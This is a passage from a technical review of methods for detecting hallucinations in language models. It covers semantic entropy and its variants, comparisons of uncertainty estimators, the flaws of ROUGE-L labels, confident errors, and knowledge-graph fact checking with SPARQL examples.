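In a later comparison, however, KLE's finer measure of similarity was not reliably better than semantic entropy. Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, reran both methods on six open models of 7 billion parameters and five question sets. Averaging their 30 results gives an AUROC of 0.766 for KLE and 0.792 for semantic entropy, and KLE scored higher in only six of the 30 cases.

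Their own method, EGKE, keeps the mathematics of KLE and replaces the entailment model with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The similarity of two answers depends on the distance between their embeddings e₁ and e₂:

w = exp(−‖e₁ − e₂‖² / 2σ²)

EGKE is roughly as accurate as methods that use an entailment model but needs less computation, because its embedding model handles all the answers in one pass, whereas an entailment model has to process every pair separately. EGKE averaged 0.793, which beats KLE and ties with semantic entropy. The tie somewhat overstates its performance, because Sankalpana and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 based on results from the same questions they report. At σ = 0.2 the average falls to 0.77. EGKE also trailed semantic entropy on arithmetic word problems for all six models, perhaps because sentences that differ only in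 a number have similar embeddings.

### Missing meanings and reworded questions

With few samples, some meanings the model could produce never appear, so the entropy comes out too low. Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, propose a correction called SHADE. It builds on the classical Good–Turing method, which in its basic form estimates the probability of unseen meanings by dividing the number of groups with only one answer by the total number of answers. If five answers form groups of 3, 1 and 1, the estimate is 2/5, or 40%. The three observed meanings then cover about 60% of the total probability, which suggests 3/0.6 = 5 meanings overall. SHADE combines a refined version of this estimate with a count based on the similarity network.

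With five samples, SHADE reduced the average error in the number of meanings from 4.2 to 2.9, measured against a count based on 100 samples. It had a smaller effect on detection. Average AUROC with five samples was 0.694 for SHADE and 0.671 for uncorrected entropy, but with ten samples uncorrected entropy scored higher, at 0.705 against 0.694. Even the gain at five samples is doubtful, because Pan and colleagues also list discrete semantic entropy, which they describe in the same terms as uncorrected entropy, at only 0.639. The unexplained gap between those two entropy scores is larger than the gain from SHADE.

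A model may also repeat an answer only because of how the question is worded. To address this, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, had a model write three paraphrases of each question and sampled eight answers to each. They also changed how answers are grouped. Their method merges identical answers first, then those with very similar embeddings, uses an entailment model for the rest, and finally corrects borderline cases.

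| AUROC, no supporting text supplied | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | Qwen3 14B, SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.828 | 0.817 | 0.766 | 0.669 |
| With paraphrases | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| With better grouping | 0.870 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.701 |
| With both | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.754 |

Paraphrases alone helped on TriviaQA and hurt on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Better grouping, the step that decides which answers agree, helped in all four cases. With better grouping, paraphrases added about 0.05 for Qwen and almost nothing for Llama. Improving the grouping is therefore the safer choice.

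### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and samples can reach the same answer through incompatible steps. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which was asked in which city a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, which was a hallucination even though the answers looked fairly consistent. One chain of reasoning settled on Smith Barney as the company, another on Ogilvy and a third on "Smith & Nance".

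Their detector, RACE, first uses a smaller model to cut each chain down to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds four scores:

- how strongly the sampled chains contradict the steps behind the main answer
- the entropy of the sampled answers
- how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers
- the share of names and other entities in the full reasoning that the shortened version leaves out, as a sign of speculation

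The table shows results averaged over seven reasoning models, with five samples per question. The comparison method, SINdex, is a variant of semantic entropy that uses only the final answers and groups them by their embeddings.

| Average AUROC | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only (SINdex) | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.703 | 0.769 |
| Answers and reasoning (RACE) | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.796 |

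RACE gains 0.03 to 0.05. Shortening the reasoning chains matters, because comparing the raw chains across samples scored only 0.54 to 0.66 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On the same questions, the original 2023 version of semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.56 for the six models it could run on, barely better than guessing. SINdex scored 0.74 to 0.78 on those models, so the answers carried a useful signal that semantic entropy mostly missed. Anyone applying semantic entropy to a reasoning model should test it first.

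RACE can catch some errors that every sampled answer repeats, as long as the reasoning differs between samples. It misses the error when the model also repeats the same false premise each time.

### What sampling costs

The model must generate a full answer for each sample, which adds computation. In a blog post about their method, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that about five samples are enough, and estimate the total computation at roughly ten times that of a single answer. Further samples soon add little. With the prompting variant of SelfCheckGPT, the correlation between passage scores and human judgements was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with twenty.

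Generating six answers can take much less than six times as long as generating one, because a server can produce them in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured 31 seconds for one answer from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and 43 seconds for that answer plus five samples. RACE's analysis took another 3 seconds. A customer who pays by the token would still pay for all six answers.

Comparing the answers takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers make 45 pairs, or 90 entailment checks if each pair is checked in both directions, but the entailment model is usually far smaller than the model that wrote the answers. Comparing each answer with only one member of each group also removes many of these checks. For the network measures, building the full table of similarities takes the most computation after sampling. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language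 Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy, the Laplacian measures and the kernel measure can all use the same table, so anyone who computes one might as well compute the others.

### Where sampling goes wrong

At temperature 0, the samples are nearly identical, so almost every question gets a score near 0. At high temperatures, the answers vary even when the model has learned the correct one. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 and Tong and colleagues at 0.8, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. The threshold for flagging an answer still depends on the temperature. For example, if a single token decides between three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the probabilities at 0.5 are 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The entropy drops from 0.80 to 0.35, though the model itself hasn't changed.

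The software can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. Llama 2 70B answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues report that the software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. An even split between the two would score 0.69, close to the 0.80 of the earlier example with three competing answers. The opposite mistake, grouping answers that differ in meaning, hides errors. In another case, the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in a question about which of the two encephalitis inflames.

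Sampled answers can differ because a question has several right answers, as with the Jane Austen novels, and taking more samples doesn't help. In a less obvious case from Lin and colleagues, a model asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could correctly say 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belongs to the 2017 season.

Long answers can differ without contradicting each other, as when one biography of a person covers family and another covers work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split a biography into atomic claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three times. A claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions, counting the original claim as one of the answers. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, this score had a higher AUROC than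 P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was true. But a paragraph with a dozen claims needs 36 extra answers even with one question per claim.

Other methods reuse the same sampled texts for all the claims. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) links each claim to the sampled responses in a network and simulates a random walk between them. Claims that the walk rarely reaches get a high uncertainty score. This avoids asking new questions for each claim, but as with SelfCheckGPT, a true detail that few of the responses mention can look invented.

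## How well do uncertainty signals find hallucinations, and which do they miss?

Uncertainty scores find wrong answers to short factual questions moderately well, but they are much less reliable for long answers and for text that should be faithful to a supplied document. They miss errors that a model makes with high confidence, and they wrongly flag correct answers that the model could have worded differently. Their measured accuracy also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong.

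### The same score works on one task and fails on another

Agnimo and colleagues ran 46 uncertainty estimators on three open models: Mistral 7B Instruct and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. The estimators include sequence probability, CCP, P(True), semantic entropy and the network measures. The models faced four tasks:

| Task | What the model writes | What counts as an error |
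| --- | --- | --- |
| RAGTruth | A summary, an answer about a passage, or prose based on structured data | At least one stretch that contradicts the supplied material or goes beyond it |
| PreciseWikiQA | A short answer from memory | The answer doesn't match a reference answer drawn from Wikipedia |
| LongWiki | A long answer from memory | Too few of its claims have support in retrieved Wikipedia passages |
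| NonExistentRefusal | An answer about an invented entity | The model accepts that the entity exists |

People labelled the RAGTruth answers, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled the others. Where the labels rest on outside evidence, it is text and never a knowledge graph. These are some of the results, averaged over the three models:

| AUROC | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
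| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Eccentricity, based on contradictions | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Attention score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

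Short factual questions suit most of the estimators best. Sequence probability needs no extra computation and reached 0.71, while the best estimators reached 0.75.

On RAGTruth, most sampling methods did no better than guessing, and several did worse. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.32 for Mistral, which means that a hallucinated answer got a lower uncertainty score than an accurate one in about two out of three pairs. One likely problem is that ten sampled summaries rarely entail one another, even if all of them are accurate. Almost every sample then forms its own group, and the score carries little information about any particular sentence.

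The hallucinated part of a RAGTruth answer is also usually small. People marked hallucinations in 1,110 of the 1,959 answers by Llama 2 13B, but the marked text made up at least a tenth of the tokens in only 479 answers, and at least a quarter in 90. Contradictions were somewhat easier to detect than unsupported additions. The best estimator for each model had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75 on contradictions and 0.58 to 0.68 on additions.

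The models accepted the invented entities of NonExistentRefusal in 83% to 96% of cases. For Llama 2 13B, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.25 on this task, which means that in three out of four pairs of a fabrication and a refusal, the model assigned a higher probability per token to the fabrication.

Two of the tasks have unusual error counts. In one of them, PreciseWikiQA, the models got 86% to 93% of the evaluated questions wrong, so the AUROC measures how well a score separates 130 to 269 correct answers from more than 1,600 wrong ones. A detector's precision falls as errors become rarer, so the same detector could be far less useful for a model that is usually right.

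LongWiki's labels depend on how many supported claims an answer makes, as well as on its accuracy. The quality score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, up to a target of 32. An answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 0.476, just below the cut-off of 0.5, so it counts as an error even though it contains no unsupported claims for an uncertainty estimate to flag.

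Agnimo and colleagues also measured how much a user would gain by withholding the most uncertain answers. Their prediction–rejection ratio compares the estimator with random withholding and with a perfect ranking:

ratio = (estimator − random) / (perfect − random)

Each term is the average quality of the remaining answers as the software withholds more of them. The best estimators scored 0.45 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.29 on LongWiki, so even on short questions they achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

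AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, scored higher than the best uncertainty estimators when it compared each answer with the Wikipedia page behind the question. It reached 0.81 against their 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA, and 0.67 against 0.65 on LongWiki. However, the test supplied the right page, which a real system would have to find first.

### Choosing between estimators

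An estimator's rank on one task is only weakly related to its rank on another. Agnimo and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. For a given model, tau between tasks averaged 0.09 to 0.13. At a tau of 0.10, the better of two estimators on one task is also better on the other in 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

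Changing the model mattered less. The average tau between models was 0.71 on LongWiki and 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, but only 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. Good results on trivia questions don't reliably predict results on summaries, so anyone choosing an estimator should test the candidates on labelled examples of the actual task.

The worst estimators were more predictable. Some methods measure how far a model's hidden states lie from those of a reference set, and two of these ranked among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. A plausible reason, suggested by Agnimo and colleagues, is that a hallucination is still ordinary output from the model, so its hidden states need not look unusual.

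Several of the best estimators rank answers similarly. Sequence probability, CCP and CocoaMSP had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with one another, even though their computations differ a lot. CCP runs an entailment model over alternative tokens. CocoaMSP draws ten more answers and multiplies the sequence-probability score by a measure of their disagreement. Combining these three would probably add little, although Agnimo and colleagues did not test any combinations. Eccentricity correlated only weakly with the other leading estimators, so combining it with one of them is more promising on the tasks where it works.

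These rankings hardly changed when Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama as the judge, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the old and new rankings. The labels changed more. On Mistral's LongWiki answers, the two judges agreed about 72% of the time on which were errors.

### Word overlap as a test of truth

An older way to label answers is to count how many words they share with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the most common version, ROUGE-L. Let L be the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For an answer of a words and a reference of r words,

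ROUGE-L = 2L / (a + r)

An answer that scores below a threshold, often 0.3, counts as a hallucination.

This penalises long answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) = 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. So would any answer of six or more words when the reference is a single word. False answers can also pass. The answer "5 June 1976" scores 0.67 against the reference "5 June 1967".

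The researchers asked people to check 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to questions from NQ-Open, a set based on real Google searches. Three people rated each answer. The table compares ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, with the human verdicts:

| | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

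ROUGE-L and the judge each found 96% of the hallucinations, but people agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels, compared with 74% of the judge's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures don't apply to ordinary answers. The judge and the people both counted a refusal to answer as a hallucination, which many definitions would not.

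Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge greatly changed some detectors' results. The table shows AUROCs on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt. Eigenscore and effective rank both measure how widely a model's hidden states spread.

| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
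| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |

The paper reports a 45.9% fall in Mistral's perplexity result, but this figure divides the drop by the lower score. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the fall is 31%. It is more informative to compare the scores with 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, and semantic entropy lost about a third.

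Word overlap doesn't always inflate results. On TriviaQA with Llama, switching from ROUGE-L to the judge raised AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy. Adding worked examples to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the two scoring methods for most detectors, probably because the examples led the models to answer in the short format of the references. With five examples, semantic entropy's average AUROC on Mistral was 0.750 under ROUGE-L and 0.732 under the judge.

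Newer work still uses these labels. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, counting an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. At that threshold, a four-word answer fails if the reference is one word. The detector's average lead over semantic entropy was 0.002 to 0.005, far smaller than the changes that switching labels can cause.

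### Answer length as a detector

If long answers count as wrong, any score that rises with length will look like a good detector. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. In the same paper, repeating the content of Mistral's answers four times without adding new claims raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 under ROUGE-L labels.

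Length remains a useful signal with better labels, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. *The Illusion of Progress* compares established detectors with three simple measures of length. These are averages over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with labels from the judge and five worked examples in the prompt:

| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
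| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread in the samples' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beat all three length measures on both models, but its lead over the best of them was only about 0.02. This comparison somewhat overstates how well length works, because the best measure differs between the models and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Counting the words in one answer still beat perplexity on Mistral.

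In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, answer length was the best signal of hallucination for Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.75. The attention score came next at 0.69. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth.

Longer answers are more likely to be labeled hallucinated because a single unsupported span is enough to mark the whole answer. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing one, 27% of three-sentence answers and 85% of eighteen-sentence answers would be labeled hallucinated. Length could therefore predict the label well even if the model were equally reliable in every sentence, but it would not help identify which sentences were unsupported.

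Among answers of similar length, the token count was only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. For Mistral, sequence probability and CCP still reached 0.64 to 0.75 in every length group, so they contained information beyond length. For the two Llama models, both fell to around chance or below. A new detector should therefore at least beat the token count, preferably among answers of similar length.

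### Confident errors despite knowledge

Better labels don't help with errors that the model makes confidently. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for the most surprising kind, in which the model can give the correct answer but confidently gives a wrong one. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions in four steps:

1. The model answered each question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times with random sampling at temperature 0.5. The researchers treated it as knowing the answer only if all six attempts matched the reference exactly.
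2. They asked the question again after a different introduction, with one worked example.
3. They kept the cases in which the model now answered incorrectly. To avoid counting alternative wordings as errors, they removed synonyms and near matches, which eliminated 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations.
4. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the runner-up, or by semantic entropy.

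They used two introductions. In "Child", the user asks for help with a big school project. "Alice-Bob" describes two students taking a difficult test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and Bob tries his best to answer. The Alice-Bob text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither introduction asks for a wrong answer.

An error counts as certain if it lies above a threshold T*, the value of t that minimises

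(hallucinations with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

Suppose four hallucinations have certainties of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95, and four correct answers have 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.62 misclassifies only the hallucination at 0.95, and no other threshold does better. That hallucination counts as a confident error, so one in four hallucinations is a confident error.

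The researchers set the certainty threshold using equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers. Correct answers are more common in practice, and using the natural mix would have lowered the threshold and classified more hallucinations as certain. Their choice therefore makes high-certainty hallucinations look rarer.

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above the best single certainty threshold, so an uncertainty detector would miss them. This range covers only errors the model made despite knowing the correct answer, so the share of confident errors among all hallucinations may be different.

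These confident errors don't appear to be random. On TriviaQA with Mistral, they overlapped by 28% between the two settings, compared with 5% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. They also persisted in a larger model. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had about the same certainty in its errors as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

Training a model to follow instructions made confident hallucinations more common. With the Child introduction, about 20% of hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. A threshold chosen on one version would therefore fail on the other.

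The follow-up study, *HACK*, used more ordinary prompts, including simple requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". With realistic prompts, the three basic models wrongly answered 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions they knew the answers to, and 7% to 11% of those from Natural Questions. High-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of these cases.

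On TriviaQA, Llama answered 66% of the questions correctly in all six attempts and 31% in none. Realistic prompts made it fail on 5.2% of the questions it had always answered correctly, or 3.4% of all questions. As a rough estimate, errors despite knowledge therefore make up a tenth of all errors, and confident errors despite knowledge make up 1% to 4%. For a small model answering trivia questions, missing knowledge causes far more errors than failing to use knowledge the model has.

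A simple uncertainty threshold performs poorly on confident hallucinations, but the model's hidden states may provide a better signal. In *HACK*, certainty-based methods did well on hallucinations in general but much worse when the model was confidently wrong despite knowing the correct answer. A probe on the hidden states was more consistent, and training it on extra examples of these errors improved it further. The hidden states may therefore contain signs of error that the output probabilities don't show.

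### Errors the model has learned as true

A model can also be confident because it learned something false. *HACK* divides hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has the correct answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the correct answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The "uninformed guess" category includes memorised falsehoods and plausible inventions that the model presents with confidence. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded both, and *HACK* measures confidence mainly in the top row. Neither study therefore shows how many of the errors in the bottom row, which are far more numerous, the model makes with confidence.

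*HACK* tested whether the errors in the two rows really differ by shifting the model's hidden states towards patterns typical of correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the model made despite having the relevant knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of those it made without it. The intervention adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer.

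Detection also depends on whether the model has the correct answer. If it does, rewording the question may bring that answer out and reveal a disagreement. A second model may also help, because different models rarely made these errors on the same questions, with overlaps of 9% to 16%. But a model that learned a falsehood has no correct answer to bring out. For example, a model whose training data ended before the Paris Olympics could name Tokyo as the most recent Summer Games host in every sample and under every rewording, and a second model with the same training cutoff could agree. Detecting this error requires an up-to-date outside source.

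Some wrong answers that seem confident may only reflect pressure to answer. In the rephrasing test by Kim and colleagues, far fewer wrong answers stayed the same across all rewordings when the model could reply "I don't know".

*Beyond Output Confidence* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines output probability with a measure of how stable the answer is over repeated runs with some randomness, to catch confident errors. It reports consistent gains over detectors that use only uncertainty, on three sets of questions. The approach should help when a model assigns a high probability to an answer it doesn't reliably repeat. A model would probably repeat a memorised falsehood reliably and with high probability, so the method would miss it.

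### Correct answers that look uncertain

Uncertainty scores also flag correct answers. One common cause is that the model can express the same fact in many ways. If a model is sure of a fact but divides its probability equally among five phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 0.2. A wrong answer to another question, with only one natural wording, could get 0.6 and look more reliable.

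Agnimo and colleagues show how much wording matters for sampling methods. They computed one of the network measures, the average dissimilarity between sampled answers, in several ways from the same samples. Its AUROC on PreciseWikiQA was 0.66 when similarity was based on shared words and 0.75 when it was based on an entailment model that checks whether the answers support each other.

Even entailment is too strict a test of agreement for long answers, because accurate answers may cover different details. On LongWiki, the measure scored 0.57 when it treated a lack of entailment as disagreement and 0.65 when it counted only contradictions. A detector for long text should therefore distinguish contradictions from differences in detail.

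Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty even among questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six, so wording isn't the only cause of low certainty. Raising the certainty threshold would catch more confident errors but also flag more correct answers, and lowering it would do the opposite. Avoiding this trade-off requires a signal that better separates correct answers from errors.

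### Old and small models

Most of these results come from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, partly because many estimators need token probabilities or hidden states, which are fully available only for open models. RAGTruth's human labels also apply to a fixed set of answers, so Agnimo and colleagues had to use the models that wrote those answers. They list tests on larger and more recent models as future work.

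These numbers may not hold for current frontier models. Stronger models make fewer errors on simple questions, which lowers a detector's precision even if its AUROC stays the same. The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. If better training mostly removes wild guesses, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, although none of these studies tests that.

Results from newer models give little reason to expect hallucinations to become easier to detect. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, P(True) worked much less well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, than for Llama 3 8B. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, frontier models stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers to questions with buried evidence. Stated confidence is only one kind of uncertainty estimate, so this result doesn't show how well semantic entropy or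 token probabilities would work on the same models.

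## How does a knowledge-graph check work, and where does it fail?

A knowledge-graph check can catch a false claim that a model repeats with confidence in every sample, because it compares the claim with facts stored outside the model. This works only if the software finds the right entry and the graph contains the relevant fact in a correct, up-to-date form. Otherwise the check may return "not found", reject a true claim or approve a false one.

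### One sentence with two facts

Take the sentence "Georgios Papanikolaou, known for the Pap test, was born on 13 May 1886." The first fact is right and the second is wrong, because he was born in 1883. Both facts come from ChatGPT. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas (2023), in *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity*, compared them with DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia, and with LODsyndesis, which joins 400 graphs including DBpedia and Wikidata. A full check of the sentence has seven steps:

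1. A language model splits the sentence into two atomic claims, "Georgios Papanikolaou is known for the Pap test" and "Georgios Papanikolaou was born on 13 May 1886".
2. The model rewrites the claims as triples: (Georgios Papanikolaou, known for, Pap test) and (Georgios Papanikolaou, date of birth, 13 May 1886).
3. The software matches the names to entities in the graph. DBpedia's name for the person is `dbr:Georgios_Papanikolaou`.
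4. It matches the relations to the graph's own relations, `dbo:knownFor` and `dbo:birthDate`.
5. It queries the graph for the values stored under each relation.
6. It compares those values with the claims. The graph has "Pap smear", which is another name for the Pap test, and 13 May 1883, which is a different date.
7. It returns "supported" for the first claim and "contradicted" for the second. A system that gives one verdict per sentence would normally flag this one, because one of its claims is contradicted.

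The query in step 5 is short. In SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs of this kind, it reads:

```
SELECT ?date WHERE {
  dbr:Georgios_Papanikolaou dbo:birthDate ?date
}
```

The answer is 1883-05-13. SPARQL also has a yes-or-no form:

```
ASK {
  dbr:Georgios_Papanikolaou dbo:birthDate "1886-05-13"^^xsd:date
}
```

This query returns "false", but it would also return "false" if the graph had no birth date for Papanikolaou. A check that uses only yes-or-no queries therefore cannot distinguish a claim the graph contradicts from one it has no data on.

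Each step can go wrong, with different effects on the verdict:

| Step | Typical error | Effect on the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting | The model leaves out a claim | No verdict, so a false claim passes unnoticed |
| Writing triples | Subject and object change places | "Not found", or a verdict on a different claim |
| Matching names | The software picks another person with the same name | Often a false contradiction |
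| Matching relations | The graph uses a different relation for the same fact | "Not found", although the graph has the fact |
| Querying | The graph stores the date in another format | A yes-or-no query rejects a true claim |
| Comparing | The software treats "Greece" and "Larissa" as rival birthplaces | False contradiction |
| Comparing | The software accepts 1886 as close enough to 1883 | A false claim passes |
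| Reporting | The system counts "not found" as false | A true claim gets flagged |

### How often the matching fails

Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, called on developers to report error rates for each step of these pipelines, but few such figures exist. Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *FLEEK*, examined 30 wrong decisions by their fact-checking tool of the same name, from Apple and the University of Michigan. They traced about 49% of the errors to the extraction of facts from the text, where triples were missing or invented and facts with several parts were wrongly split. Extraction errors affect every later step, even when the graph is good.

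Language models also have trouble with the direction of a relation. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, cite an experiment in which ChatGPT noticed reversed relations between two concepts only 30% of the time. "Socrates taught Plato" and "Plato taught Socrates" contain the same names and the same relation, so a loose comparison could easily treat one as support for the other.

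Matching relations is hard because a model doesn't reliably use the graph's vocabulary, even when told to. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas asked GPT-3.5 for 2,000 facts about Greek people, places and events in DBpedia's format. The model used 334 different relation names, of which DBpedia contained only 190. For events, DBpedia contained 49 of the 140 names the model used.

The share of correct facts that a knowledge-graph check can confirm depends heavily on how it matches them to the graph. Of the 2,000 facts from ChatGPT, 1,461 were correct, but an exact search of DBpedia found only 441 of these, or 30%. When a search failed, the software looked for triples with the same subject and relation, or the same subject and object. If there were none, it ranked every triple about the subject by how similar it was in meaning to ChatGPT's fact. With up to three candidates per fact, people could confirm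 1,156 of the correct facts, or 79%. One match linked Aristophanes to his play *Lysistrata* through "author", where ChatGPT had used "notable works".

The similarity score is useful for finding candidate matches but can't establish whether a fact is true. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas found that some false facts scored very high because they differed from the truth only in a number, a date or a place. By contrast, all 441 facts with an identical or equivalent triple in DBpedia were correct.

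### When a missing fact means nothing

Public knowledge graphs are incomplete, so the absence of a triple doesn't show that a claim is false. This is called the open-world assumption. The opposite, closed-world assumption is reasonable for an airline's database of its own flights, because a flight that isn't listed doesn't exist.

Let V be the set of values that the graph lists for a claim's subject and relation. A cautious check then follows these rules:

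- **Supported:** the claimed value matches a value in V.
- **Contradicted:** V is not empty, the relation allows only one value, and the claimed value is incompatible with it.
- **Not found:** everything else.

A person has only one date of birth, so if the graph gives 1883, it contradicts a model's claim of 1886. But a person can have several employers, and the graph may have recorded only one. If it lists only Cornell University for Papanikolaou and a model writes that he worked at New York Hospital, the right verdict is "not found".

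FLEEK uses the number of values the graph returns to guess whether a relation allows only one. If the graph returns a single value, FLEEK labels any other value "questionable". If the graph returns a list, such as a person's professions, FLEEK also searches the web before rejecting a claim. This works for birth dates, but it would wrongly label the claim about New York Hospital questionable, because an incomplete list with one entry looks the same as a relation that allows only one value. Recording in advance which relations allow only one value would be safer.

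Even for those relations, two values contradict each other only if they can't both be true. Mountantonakis and Tzitzikas describe a false claim that a person was born in Thessaloniki. The closest triple in DBpedia gave the birthplace as Greece, which is consistent with the claim because Thessaloniki is in Greece. The second-closest gave Larissa, a different city, which contradicts it. A check that stopped at the first triple would have missed the contradiction.

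Treating every difference as a contradiction is also risky. In their data, DBpedia had no exact match for 501 of the 2,000 facts but did have a triple with the same subject and relation. Of those 501, 250 were correct and 251 were wrong, so rejecting them all would have flagged almost as many true claims as false ones. People could see that 202 of the 250 correct facts agreed with the graph, as with "Pap test" and "Pap smear", so a good comparison step would avoid most of these false alarms.

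Finding some contradictions requires checking more than one relation. If a graph records that a person died in 1962, that date rules out a claim that the person started a new job in 1970, even if the graph has no information about jobs. The software needs an extra rule to draw that conclusion, because a query about employers would return nothing useful.

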